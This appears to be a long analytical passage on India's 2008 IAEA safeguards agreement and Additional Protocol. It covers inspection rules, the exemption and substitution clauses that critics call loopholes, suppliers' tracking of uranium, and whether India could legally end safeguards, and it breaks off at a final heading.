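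The agency may also make a special inspection if its study of a report suggests that one is desirable, or if "any unforeseen circumstance requires immediate action" (paragraph 63). It does not need the Board's permission and only has to inform the Board afterwards. Even in a special inspection, however, inspectors may inspect only "items subject to this Agreement" (paragraph 55). Paragraph 63 would not allow them to enter an unlisted enrichment plant, even if a satellite photograph showed something odd there.

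### How often inspectors may visit a reactor

The limit on routine visits to a reactor depends on how useful its nuclear material would be for weapons. The agreement measures this in "effective kilograms" (paragraph 115). A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90 percent as 810. Natural uranium counts as one ten-thousandth of its weight.

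The number of routine inspections the agency may make depends on the largest of three quantities it calculates for the reactor: the nuclear material the reactor holds, the amount that passes through it in a year, and the most plutonium or other special fissionable material it could produce in a year (paragraph 67).

| Effective kilograms | Maximum routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
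| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| More than 10, up to 60 | One more for each further 5, reaching 12 |
| More than 60 | Right of access at all times |

This example assumes that one of India's 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors uses 31 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Its plutonium output can be calculated from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power* (2014), which estimates that India's eight unsafeguarded reactors, with a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts, could make about 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year.

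- Uranium: 31,000 kg × 0.0001 = 3.1 effective kilograms
- Plutonium: 1,250 kg × 220 ÷ 2,350 = about 117 kg, or 117 effective kilograms

The uranium alone would allow one routine inspection a year, but the plutonium takes the reactor well past the 60-kilogram threshold, so inspectors have access at all times. The exact uranium figure makes little difference, because the reactor would have to take in more than 600 tonnes a year to cross the threshold on uranium alone. India could not reduce the inspectors' rights by running the reactor slowly, because the table uses the maximum the reactor could produce.

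Access at all times means that the agency can skip the usual advance notice where effective safeguards require it, under procedures agreed with India (paragraph 60). Under the agreement, continuous inspection is expected only at reprocessing, conversion and fuel-fabrication plants above 60 effective kilograms. The agency must still keep visits to reactors to a minimum, so the table shows the agency's rights, not the number of visits it makes. These rules all come from the 1968 model and were not relaxed for India.

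### Doubts, disputes and non-compliance

If the agency finds an apparent inconsistency, it must give India an opportunity to explain before drawing any conclusions (paragraph 106). The 1968 model has no such clause. The clause might slow the agency down, since the agreement sets no deadline for India's reply. But India could not use it to stall forever, because the agency may draw conclusions once India has had the opportunity to explain, whether or not India takes it.

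The two sides try to settle disputes by negotiation, and India may ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement (paragraph 105). The agreement does not provide for an outside arbitrator.

Only the Board can find India in non-compliance. It must then call on India to correct the non-compliance "forthwith", and if India fails to do so within a reasonable time, the Board may take the measures listed in Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute (paragraph 103). These include cutting off agency assistance, demanding the return of material and equipment supplied through the agency, and suspending a state's membership rights. The Statute also requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, whereas under paragraph 103 it makes "such reports as it deems appropriate". The difference may not matter much, because the paragraph refers back to the Statute.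 The agency has no force of its own, so the heaviest penalty would probably be suppliers ending their sales to India.

Some departures from the 1968 model favour India and others favour the inspectors.

| Subject | 1968 model | 2008 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Listing plants | By an agreement that covers them | By letter, on India's sole determination (13, 14) |
| India's other nuclear work | No clause | The agency must not hinder or interfere with it (5) |
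| Sensitive design information | No clause | India may keep it in India (42) |
| Supply failures | No clause | India reports disruption caused by a breach (52(c)) |
| Unresolved questions | General duty to consult | No conclusions before India can clarify (106) |
| Progress of construction, first inspections | Only if the agreement provides for them | Included (51, 61) |
| New inspection technology | General promise to review the system | Procedures can include new methods (37) |
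| Accounting system and physical security | Records for each plant | India must also maintain an overall accounting system and protect the sites (99, 100) |

Ramakumar argues that the clauses critics attack most, those on exempting, exchanging and mixing material, are standard 1968 text already in India's earlier agreements. He finds it "very intriguing" that people saw them as a problem only in 2008.

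### India's Additional Protocol

In July 2005, India promised an Additional Protocol covering its civilian facilities. The Board approved one on 3 March 2009, and India signed it on 15 May. It took effect on 25 July 2014, when India's ambassador notified the agency that India had completed its legal steps (IAEA, *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force*, 2014).

The 1997 model text is meant to find nuclear work that a state has concealed. India accepted only a small part of it, according to Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* and Varadarajan's *India and the Additional Protocol* (2009). Varadarajan worked from the text itself.

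| Subject | Model text | India's Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | The state reports them | India reports them |
| Nuclear imports | The state reports them | No reporting |
| Uranium mines and fuel-cycle research | The state reports on them | No reporting |
| Visits to undeclared locations | Possible, under "complementary access" | None |
| Environmental samples | Allowed as part of that access | None |
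| Inspectors' visas and data links | Multiple-entry visas, free communications | The same |

The International Panel on Fissile Materials says the export duty covers only shipments to non-nuclear-weapon states above 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year. It counts 30 specific reporting duties in the model text and thinks the export duty is the only new one India accepted. India's Protocol also forbids the agency from hindering nuclear activities outside the safeguards agreement.

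The agreement allows the agency's cameras and measuring devices at listed plants to send their readings out directly, so inspectors do not have to travel to India to collect them. Varadarajan expected this to lead eventually to fewer visits and lower costs for both sides.

India was entitled to choose which of the model's provisions to accept. When the Board approved the model, it let the nuclear-weapon states select the measures they thought useful, and let "other states" outside the NPT accept whichever measures they were prepared to. Varadarajan reports that an Indian delegate introduced the phrase about other states. In September 2008 India sent the agency a list of the provisions it would accept and asked for a draft based on it.

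According to a February 2009 cable from the American mission in Vienna, later released by WikiLeaks, the agency's safeguards officials and lawyers saw India's draft Additional Protocol as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. It also reported that the staff had worked hard on a text that would have covered India's civilian programme, but India stripped out much of it, and they felt they had wasted their time. Vilmos Cserveny, an assistant director general, conceded that some people would call the result a "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol", but defended it as another step in bringing India into the non-proliferation mainstream. Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) reproduces part of the cable, and a reader's comment below the article quotes more.

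Because the Protocol covers no facilities, Carlson calls it "the most limited of all". The closest comparisons are the Russian and Chinese protocols. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol*, these also give inspectors no physical access, but they require both countries to report nuclear imports as well as exports, and fuel-cycle work they do with non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States accepted nearly the whole model text but reserved the right to exclude sites and information for national security reasons. NTI describes the British protocol as applying only to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states. Carlson describes it as broader, but even on NTI's reading it goes well beyond India's.

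Varadarajan agrees that India's Protocol is less demanding than those of the five nuclear-weapon states, and he credits India's negotiators for this. In his view, the Board had accepted that unsafeguarded work inside India was no longer a proliferation concern, and the remaining concern was what India might export.

### India's defence of the Protocol

The model text helps inspectors search for undeclared nuclear activities in countries that have promised to have none. India has never made that promise, and everyone knows it has unsafeguarded plants, so its defenders argue that a search for them would be pointless.

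The argument came up in 2014, when Robert Kelley and Brian Cloughley reported for the defence publisher IHS Jane's that India might be building a new uranium plant near Mysore that could support submarine reactors or thermonuclear weapons. They noted that the Protocol gave inspectors no access to the site. Sethi replied in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* that the Mysore enrichment plant had been public knowledge for decades and made fuel for nuclear submarines. Access under the full model text might have shown which account of the new construction was right, but no nuclear-weapon state would open a military fuel plant to inspectors either.

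Sethi, an Indian nuclear policy specialist, adds that multiple-entry visas make short-notice inspections easier, that unattended monitoring at civilian sites is a real gain, and that every nuclear-weapon state keeps some sites closed. Ramakumar points out that India is the only state with a 1968-type agreement to have accepted an Additional Protocol; Israel and Pakistan have not. The Indian government told parliament that ratifying the protocol showed its support for non-proliferation and would help it expand nuclear power (Lok Sabha, *Ratification of Additional Nuclear Protocol*, 2014).

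These arguments explain why India would not let inspectors search the whole country, but not why the Protocol leaves out the civilian plants India had already opened. India could have agreed to environmental sampling and wider access at Kakrapar or Narora, for example, without exposing a weapons plant. That would have been much closer to what it promised in 2005, and Carlson's criticism holds on this point.

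### What the agency concludes each year

The agency sums up its findings in an annual safeguards statement. The Board took up the report for 2025 on 9 June 2026, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). The IAEA's published conclusions for 2024 show how much the wording depends on the type of agreement.

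| States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 75 with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 61 more with both, where the agency was still looking into possible undeclared activities | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 31 with comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
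| India, Israel and Pakistan | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

The agency can reach the conclusion in the top row only if it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency's conclusion about India would still be true if India doubled its production of weapons plutonium at the unlisted Dhruva reactor.

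India's result looks similar to the result for states whose "declared" material stayed in peaceful use, but it is weaker because India breaks no rule by leaving a plant off its list. If one of those other states leaves civilian material undeclared, it commits a violation that inspectors can pursue.

Ramakumar cites the unbroken run of favourable conclusions as proof of India's "impeccable non-proliferation record". These conclusions are good evidence that India has kept its promise about the listed plants and imported fuel. Even Carlson does not accuse India of diverting safeguarded material.

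## How material crosses between inspected and uninspected plants

India's inspected and uninspected reactors depend on the same chain of mines, fuel plants and reprocessing plants. Because material moves between these plants, a list of inspected sites does not by itself separate the country's two nuclear programmes. The 2008 agreement also covers only things, so no clause prevents an engineer who learns to handle plutonium at an inspected plant from using that skill at an uninspected one.

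The agreement therefore includes rules for material that moves between inspected and uninspected plants. Most of them protect the amount of material under safeguards quite well, but one allows India to make unsafeguarded plutonium in a reactor that runs partly on safeguarded fuel.

### Three streams

Many people assume that the Separation Plan sorted India's facilities into civilian and military ones. Robertson and Carlson (2016), in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, count three groups:

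- **Civilian safeguarded:** the plants open to inspectors, such as the 14 reactors India promised in 2006.
- **Civilian unsafeguarded:** plants that serve the power programme but are closed to inspectors, such as the Kalpakkam breeder.
- **Military:** plants that serve the weapons programme, such as the Dhruva reactor.

The second group causes most of the difficulty because its plants can make electricity and weapons material at the same time. Robertson and Carlson expected this overlap to grow as India expanded enrichment and reprocessing.

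### Plants under temporary safeguards

Inspectors may enter an unlisted plant, such as the reprocessing plant at Tarapur, only while it holds safeguarded material (paragraph 11(f)). Even then, if an unlisted reprocessing plant holds both safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel, India and the agency may agree to confine safeguards to the fuel store until operators move fuel into the rest of the plant (paragraph 84). The number of inspections depends on how fast safeguarded fuel arrives (paragraph 82). When the plant holds no safeguarded material, operators can use the same equipment on fuel from uninspected reactors without any inspector present.

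The five nuclear-weapon states have no such arrangement. Carlson points out that their agreements never allow safeguarded material in an unsafeguarded plant, or unsafeguarded material in a safeguarded one.

India may also use its own unsafeguarded uranium in a listed reactor, but this is less of a concern. The plutonium made there stays under safeguards, and the leftover uranium can leave safeguards only after operators have separated it from the plutonium (paragraphs 11(c) and 30(b)).

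### The 30 percent rule

Paragraph 25 exempts part of a reactor's plutonium from safeguards. It applies under these conditions:

- The reactor is not in the Annex. All plutonium from a listed reactor is under safeguards, whatever the fuel.
- Safeguarded nuclear material in the reactor is the only reason the plutonium would come under safeguards. If the reactor also used safeguarded heavy water or equipment, the exemption would not apply.
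- The safeguarded material contains less than 30 percent of all the fissile isotopes in the reactor. Each change of fuel requires a new calculation.

If the conditions hold, the share of the plutonium under safeguards equals the safeguarded share of the fissile isotopes. For a reactor that makes 100 kilograms of plutonium, the results are:

| Safeguarded share of fissile isotopes | Plutonium under safeguards | Plutonium outside safeguards |
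|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 kg | 90 kg |
| 20% | 20 kg | 80 kg |
| 29% | 29 kg | 71 kg |
| 30% or more | 100 kg | 0 kg |

An operator who wanted unsafeguarded plutonium would therefore keep the safeguarded share just under 30 percent.

*India's Bilateral Obligations* (2015), by Carnegie Endowment nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, describes a hypothetical case that Kalman Robertson, then at the Australian National University, put to an Australian parliamentary committee. India loads a reactor with 25 percent Australian material and 75 percent unsafeguarded material, and runs it only briefly so that the plutonium is weapons-grade. A quarter of the irradiated fuel stays under safeguards, and the rest goes to an uninspected plant that extracts plutonium for bombs. Robertson thought one could reasonably argue that Australian uranium would then indirectly benefit the weapons programme. He considered this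 a much lower standard than the one in Australia's agreements with Russia and China.

The benefit would probably be modest. If the two fuels are alike, the rule gives India about as much unsafeguarded plutonium from each tonne of its own uranium as burning that uranium alone would. India would mainly save fuel. Making weapons-grade plutonium uses up uranium quickly because the fuel must be removed early, and in Robertson's case imports would cover a quarter of the uranium needed. This is a version of the critics' 2008 objection that foreign fuel frees Indian uranium for weapons.

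### Suspension and substitution

Paragraph 26 also allows safeguards to be suspended temporarily on small amounts of material that India sends for processing, testing or research, if the agency has approved the arrangement. The limit is 1 kilogram for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

Paragraph 27 has no such ceiling for spent fuel on its way to reprocessing, but India must put substitute material under safeguards in the meantime. The substitute can be equivalent material of the same element. For up to six months it can also be uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, with as much uranium-235 by weight as the spent fuel has plutonium. To temporarily suspend safeguards on 45 kilograms of plutonium, India would have to put 50 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs, under safeguards.

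Paragraph 30(d) allows permanent swaps. India may withdraw material if the agency agrees and India replaces it with the same element from outside safeguards. The replacement must contain at least the same weight of fissile isotopes, in a similar or higher concentration. To withdraw 100 kilograms of plutonium that was 70 percent fissile, India would have to supply plutonium of about that quality or better, containing at least 70 kilograms of fissile isotopes. India therefore could not withdraw weapons-grade plutonium and replace it with lower-grade plutonium.

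These conditions cover weight and isotopes but not chemical form. As worded, they could allow operators to replace separated plutonium with plutonium still in spent fuel, which is much further from being usable in a weapon. The agency's right to refuse such a swap is the only protection against this.

### Mixed batches

A plant may process safeguarded and unsafeguarded material together. The two must be measured and sampled separately as early as possible. If that cannot be done, safeguards cover the whole batch during processing, and India and the agency then agree on which part of the output will stay under safeguards (paragraphs 84 and 94).

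India must give notice before it blends safeguarded material with unsafeguarded material, so that inspectors can check the operation (paragraph 95). The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded part supplies at least 30 percent of the fissile isotopes and the blending makes the unsafeguarded part richer in them. In other cases, paragraph 96 sets the amount that must stay under safeguards, and for plutonium that amount must pass two tests.

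Suppose India blends 10 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium that is 60 percent fissile with 30 kilograms of unsafeguarded plutonium that is 90 percent fissile.

- **The blend:** 6 kg + 27 kg = 33 kg of fissile isotopes in 40 kg of plutonium, or 82.5 percent
- **Safeguarded share:** 6 ÷ 33 = 18 percent, which is below the threshold
- **First test, weight times the square of the fissile fraction:** (10 × 0.60²) ÷ 0.825² = 5.3 kg
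- **Second test, at least as many fissile atoms as before:** 6 ÷ 0.825 = 7.3 kg

The larger figure applies, so 7.3 kilograms of the blend stays under safeguards and India may take the other 32.7 kilograms. That portion contains 27 kilograms of fissile isotopes, as much as India put in, but is less suitable for weapons.

The rule protects a quantity of material, not particular atoms. After blending, some atoms that a supplier sold for peaceful use will be in the unsafeguarded portion. The supplier may object even if the accounts balance.

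### The grey zone and the proposed repairs

*India's Nuclear Safeguards* (Carlson, 2018) concludes that these arrangements create an "unverified grey zone" between military and civilian material, and that they cannot verify that India is not using safeguarded material to benefit military purposes. "Benefit" is broader than diversion, so India could use safeguarded material to benefit military purposes while obeying every paragraph of the agreement, as in Robertson's example.

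The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported more of the paper's argument in January 2018. Carlson wrote that India could use its safeguarded and unsafeguarded programmes together to get as much fissile material as possible. He also called the dual-purpose plants strategically provocative, because Pakistan counts the breeders as part of India's military programme.

In 2016 Robertson and Carlson proposed that India renounce the options that let safeguarded items help produce unsafeguarded material, and that it put the most sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. In 2018 Carlson called for changes to both the Separation Plan and the safeguards agreement. He suggested that if India was reluctant, Pakistan could set an example by concluding a better agreement of its own.

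India would give up very little by making the first repair if it does not use these options, and it could announce the change without amending anything. The second would reopen the hardest argument of 2006, because Carlson's concern covers the breeders as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### India's defenders

The wording mostly supports Ramakumar's reply that the disputed provisions are standard. The IAEA's 1968 model contains nearly identical rules on partial exemption, suspension, substitution and blending. Paragraph 11(f) is phrased differently, but the model also covers plants that came under safeguards only because they held safeguarded material. The agency had applied such rules in India since 1969.

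These rules may not suit a country with a large power industry and a growing arsenal, even though nobody created them as a favour to India.

India's defenders can also point out that substitute material must match what it replaces in quantity and quality. This is a good answer to complaints about paragraph 30(d), and the blending rule offers similar protection. But the matching requirement does not resolve the complaint about paragraph 25, which exempts newly made plutonium without requiring anything in exchange.

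An Indian journal article, *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754* (2019), makes the stronger claim that the parties examined every aspect of the safeguards to ensure that India gained no flexibility to use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded activities. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 25 of the agreement, under which safeguarded fuel can help run a reactor that makes mostly unsafeguarded plutonium.

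The best defence is that the exemption's existence does not show that India uses it. To use it, India would have to admit inspectors to an unlisted reactor, and it can avoid those inspections by running the reactor entirely on Indian uranium. India would also risk losing its foreign fuel supply if a seller found out.

### Whether suppliers may track their own uranium

However, a seller might not find out. IAEA safeguards take no account of where uranium came from, and the agency's confidentiality rules generally prevent it from telling a supplier what it learns in India. Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union therefore usually require buyers to help them track the material they supply, so they can check that nobody has enriched it to weapons grade, passed it to another country or reprocessed it without their consent.

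Hibbs (2015), in *Tracking India's Imported Uranium*, explains that a supplier tracks its uranium by flagging it on arrival and accounting for it through conversion, fuel fabrication, use in a reactor and reprocessing. This requires data on losses at each plant and on burnup, a measure of how much energy the fuel has yielded. India collected data that would have made such tracking possible, but refused to give Canada and the United States all they asked for. Hibbs suggests India may have refused because these governments had let it use their material in plants that also produce material for weapons.

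India maintained that IAEA safeguards were enough. In January 2015 government sources said there would be "no bilateral safeguards", according to Firstpost's *Centre releases details of Indo-US nuclear deal*. India's argument is partly right, because the agency checks that safeguarded uranium stays in peaceful use whoever sold it. But those checks cannot show a supplier that India has kept the extra conditions in their contract. Australia, for example, would not learn from them that its uranium had gone into a reactor where the 30 percent rule applied.

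The suppliers looked for ways around the refusal. Canada could use commercial operating data from Canadian-designed reactors. The United States appeared to have decided to supply only finished fuel for American-built reactors. That fuel would stay in what Carlson calls a self-contained "bubble", and India would provide enough operating data for American officials to calculate how much plutonium it produced.

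A supplier can also prevent some transfers between inspected and uninspected plants by contract. The United States did this for reprocessing in a 2010 agreement with India, which requires IAEA safeguards on both American-origin material and the plants that reprocess it, according to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. India therefore cannot send this fuel to a plant that is inspected only temporarily.

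Australia took much longer to agree on terms. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in September 2014, but still needed an administrative arrangement to cover the tracking. Robertson told the parliamentary committee that, unlike Australia's other agreements, this one set no consequences if the buyer broke its core terms. The agreement also provided only for vague "appropriate verification measures" if IAEA inspection ended. Carlson told the committee that India had asked in 2006 for the same conditions as other buyers and now wanted weaker ones.

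The committee largely endorsed the agreement in September 2015 but advised against selling any uranium until India accepted substantial changes, according to New Matilda's *India nuclear deal wins partial support amidst arms race concerns* (2015). The two governments signed the administrative arrangement only in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). The signature alone does not show which side conceded on tracking. India had other suppliers in the meantime, and Hibbs had warned that suppliers with looser tracking, such as Kazakhstan, put commercial pressure on stricter ones.

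### Whether India has diverted anything

There is no public evidence that India has diverted safeguarded material under the 2008 agreement, and the agency's yearly conclusions have all been favourable. Ramakumar makes the stronger claim that the safeguarded and unsafeguarded programmes have coexisted "without overlapping".

No one can confirm that last claim from the public record. If India made unsafeguarded plutonium under paragraph 25, it would be using an exemption rather than diverting material. The agency could still reach its usual conclusion, and the public would probably not learn that India had used the exemption.

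## Whether India can end the inspections

Under the 2008 agreement, India can add a plant to the inspected list by letter, but inspections of a listed plant end only when India and the agency jointly decide that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. Yet the preamble says India may take "corrective measures" if its foreign fuel supply stops, and Indian officials suggested in 2008 that these could include ending safeguards. India, the United States and the agency never publicly settled what the phrase meant. The more convincing reading is that India has no right to withdraw a working reactor from inspections on its own, though its case is stronger for reactors it built itself than for imported ones.

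### Lifelong inspections and lifelong fuel

The Hyde Act, the American law that allowed the deal, required safeguards "in perpetuity". Rust explains that this means safeguards last as long as an item is used for nuclear work that concerns the agency, even if the supplier has stopped deliveries. Without such a rule, a buyer could wait for trade to end and then use what it had already bought to make weapons.

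India had the opposite worry, because it had lost its American fuel at Tarapur. It wanted its acceptance of inspections to depend on fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. In July 2005 the prime minister's office had gone further, saying that nuclear-weapon states could move facilities from the civilian to the military category and that it saw no reason why India should not do the same (quoted by the Indian strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney, in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*). India had dropped this claim by March 2006. The Separation Plan promised safeguards in perpetuity, but the promise followed a sentence about corrective measures and was made "taking into account" those measures.

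The preamble to the 2008 agreement, as published by the IAEA, calls reliable access to foreign fuel and support for a strategic fuel reserve "an essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards. It adds that India "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation" of its civilian reactors. The agreement does not define these measures. Kakodkar, the atomic energy chief, called them "unspecified sovereign actions", according to the Congressional Research Service. Rust thinks both governments kept their interpretations vague to avoid helping critics.

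Some corrective measures would cause no legal difficulty. India could draw on stored fuel, buy from another country, or load its own uranium, which the agreement allows in a listed reactor. These measures could keep a reactor running without ending inspections, which weakens the argument that withdrawing it would be a way to "ensure uninterrupted operation". Withdrawal would mainly free India to use the reactor's future plutonium for weapons.

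### The clauses on ending safeguards

The numbered paragraphs, which create the actual rights and duties, deal with the end of safeguards in four places:

- **Paragraph 29:** ending safeguards on any item must take into account GOV/1621, an IAEA Board document of 20 August 1973.
- **Paragraph 30(f):** nuclear material leaves safeguards when the terms that put it there "no longer apply, by expiration of this Agreement or otherwise".
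- **Paragraph 32:** a listed facility leaves safeguards after India and the agency have jointly determined that it is "no longer usable for any nuclear activity" relevant to safeguards.
- **Paragraph 109:** the agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, or until both parties agree to end it.

India cannot leave by giving notice, as a member of the NPT can. Paragraph 52(c), on reporting a supplier's breach, offers no remedy.

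Two days before the Board's vote, three American specialists reviewed the draft in *IAEA-Indian Nuclear Safeguards Agreement* (Kimball, McGoldrick and Scheinman, 2008). They reported that Indian officials were relying on the preamble and paragraphs 4, 29, 30(f) and 52(c) to suggest that India could end safeguards, but concluded that none of these provisions allowed it. They unsuccessfully urged the Board to make India say so publicly or to amend the text.

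### What GOV/1621 says

GOV/1621 is formally restricted, but a book edited by Jozef Goldblat reproduced it in 1985, and the agency has published a summary of the decision behind it. The document filled a gap in the 1968 model (reprinted in part by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The model says only that it is "desirable" for safeguards to continue on the material a plant produces, and it does not specify how long an agreement should last. The 1971 agreement for Tarapur ran for the term of the American supply agreement, so safeguards could in principle have expired while the reactors still worked.

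According to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), the Board agreed on two principles in 1973: an agreement should last as long as the state actually uses the supplied items, and the parties' duties should continue for supplied nuclear material, and for material produced with any supplied item, until the agency ends safeguards under the model's rules.

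Both principles concern items that one country supplies to another. India built eight of its listed reactors itself before offering them for inspection, and the 1973 decision, GOV/1621, contains much less about reactors like these. Kimball and colleagues nevertheless read it as letting safeguards end only when the agency finds that material has been consumed, exported or made unusable. Chellaney, who believed the text was not public, also understood it to require permanent safeguards.

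### The argument for withdrawal

The fullest case for India comes from Varadarajan, in *Termination of safeguards on indigenous reactors*. He argued as follows:

1. The 1968 model says when safeguards on nuclear material end, but not when safeguards on a reactor end.
2. An annex to GOV/1621 says the conditions for removing facilities "could be based on paragraph 26" of the model, which covers material.
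3. Paragraph 26(f) releases material once "the conditions specified in the safeguards agreement" no longer apply.
4. India accepted safeguards on the condition that it had reliable fuel, as the preamble and paragraph 4 show.
5. If a supplier cuts off the fuel, that condition fails. India may then end safeguards on a reactor it built itself, once all foreign material has left it.

The main problem with Varadarajan's argument is paragraph 32, which he does not discuss. That paragraph sets a separate rule covering every listed facility, whoever built it, so the rule on material is not needed for facilities. The drafters also changed the wording he relies on, from "conditions" in the 1968 model to "the terms of this Agreement" in paragraph 30(f). A reason for consenting that appears in the preamble might count as a condition, but it is harder to call it a term.

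Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, also said on the day of the vote that the termination clauses "override any general clauses in the agreement", according to the Congressional Research Service.

Chellaney opposed the deal because he thought India had received too little, and he argued that India had won no real right to withdraw. He called the reference to corrective measures "cosmetic". He wrote that the agency had promised India no fuel and that its Board would decide any dispute. He also noticed that Indian officials, who had dismissed the Hyde Act's policy statements as non-binding, were now relying on a preamble themselves.

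Most of Chellaney's case is persuasive, but his argument about the word "may" is not. He wrote that "may", instead of "shall", shows that India has no entitlement to corrective measures. Paragraph 63, however, also uses "may" to give the agency its right to make special inspections. The problem for India is that its "may" is in the preamble and the agreement does not define "corrective measures". Chellaney also conceded that two legal papers on GOV/1621 suggested India might be able to withdraw its own eight reactors after removing all supplied material. He thought paragraph 32 and the purpose of the bargain weighed against this reading.

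Jeffrey Lewis, an American non-proliferation specialist, saw a different loophole. His concern, set out in Arms Control Wonk's *India Safeguards Agreement Stinks* (2008), was that India would never list the eight reactors in the Annex and that they would come under safeguards only while they held imported fuel. India could then end inspections by unloading the fuel. India did list all eight, so paragraph 32 now protects the safeguards on them, but Lewis's point still applies to unlisted reactors.

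### How treaty law treats the preamble

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of a treaty's text and context. A preamble can show what the parties were trying to achieve and help clarify an ambiguous clause, but it does not normally create a right by itself or override a clear clause. The convention covers only treaties between states, but courts largely treat its rules on interpretation as customary law.

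ElBaradei took much the same position in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said the agreement "should be read as an integral whole", with the preamble as "contextual background", and that inspectors would apply safeguards according to the agreement's terms. Each side could cite part of this statement to support its own reading.

Several Board members stated for the record that the preamble was not operational, or that India's rules on ending safeguards were the same as in any other agreement of the 1968 type. Kakodkar replied after the vote without contradicting them directly. Varadarajan (2008), in *India, the IAEA and the art of ‘reservation’*, points out that Kakodkar repeated the phrase "integral whole" and said the negotiators had "also" used the guidance for 1968-type agreements, which implied that India's rights went further. Such a statement lets India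 keep making that argument, but India could not add a right to the agreement by announcing it afterwards.

India might also rely on the doctrine of changed circumstances, under which a treaty may stop being binding when the circumstances that led to it have changed fundamentally. Rust reports that ElBaradei mentioned this doctrine on 1 August, which Rust thinks supports India's reading. The published statement, however, refers only to "the general rules of international law".

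The preamble's words "an essential basis" closely resemble the test for changed circumstances in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But Article 62 also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and that it radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The preamble explicitly mentions a possible disruption of fuel supplies, so the parties did foresee one. A cut-off would make the bargain worse for India, but it would not make the inspections more demanding. The International Court of Justice has said that pleas of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

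### If India tested a weapon

Suppose India carries out a nuclear test, its suppliers stop sending fuel, and India wants to take back Narora 1, a reactor it built itself and listed in 2014.

The United States would deny that the fuel assurances covered this kind of disruption. *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008) quotes the State Department's view that "disruption" meant an interruption that was not India's fault, such as a trade war or a company's failure to deliver. The department also said the United States could stop supplies immediately after a test. William Burns, a senior State Department official, told a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2008 that India kept a sovereign right to test and the United States a sovereign right to respond. India would struggle even to file a report under paragraph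 52(c), because a supplier that uses a right to stop deliveries has not breached its contract.

India would next unload the foreign fuel from Narora. That fuel would stay under safeguards, as would the plutonium the reactor had made while it was listed. India would then tell the agency that it no longer had a basis for inspecting the reactor. The agency would answer that paragraph 32 did not allow safeguards to end because Narora still worked. India could take the question to the Board, but the Board might include governments that had just cut off India's fuel.

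India could still lock the inspectors out. The Board would probably find it in non-compliance, but the usual deterrent, the loss of foreign fuel, would be weaker because India would already have lost much of its supply over the test. Some suppliers might have kept supplying India after the test. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2009 agreement under which Russia would keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. Expelling inspectors would put such supplies at risk, since the NSG's guidelines count illegally terminating safeguards as a violation.

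In return, India would gain one small reactor for making plutonium, in addition to the eight power reactors already closed to inspectors. Varadarajan expected strong international opposition to any withdrawal, even if the text had explicitly allowed it. He instead advised India to stockpile five to seven years of fuel for each safeguarded reactor.

### If the reactor came from abroad

India's case would be much weaker at Kudankulam, where Russia supplied the reactors. Removing the foreign fuel would not help, because the reactors were also supplied from abroad. GOV/1621 was written for this situation, and Varadarajan accepts that supplied plants stay under safeguards as long as they are in use.

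A supplier can also protect itself by contract. India's agreement with the United States requires safeguards on supplied equipment and material, and on the plutonium made with them, for as long as they remain under India's control. If IAEA safeguards fail, the two governments must arrange an alternative. The State Department told Congress that corrective measures could not weaken this duty, even after the agreement ended.

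| Reactor | Why inspectors have access | What would end their access |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, using safeguarded fuel | It holds safeguarded material | India removes everything that is under safeguards |
| Indian-built and listed, such as Narora 1 | India put it in the Annex | A joint finding that it is no longer usable; India might argue that a fuel cut-off is enough |
| Imported and listed, such as Kudankulam 1 | India listed it, and the supply terms require safeguards | A joint finding that it is no longer usable; the supplier may have further rights by contract |

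### Whether India has used the clause

Nothing in the public record suggests that India has ever invoked corrective measures to end safeguards. All the published changes to the Annex have been additions.

India's better protection was its control over when to list each plant. Kakodkar said in July 2008 that India would identify a facility as civilian only if the facility benefited from full nuclear cooperation. Early in 2009, India reached fuel arrangements with Russian and Kazakh companies, months before it listed its first plants. Because India listed its reactors in stages, it could have held back the later ones if deliveries had failed. Once it listed a reactor, it could no longer use that reactor as leverage.

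### Goldschmidt's irreversible safeguards

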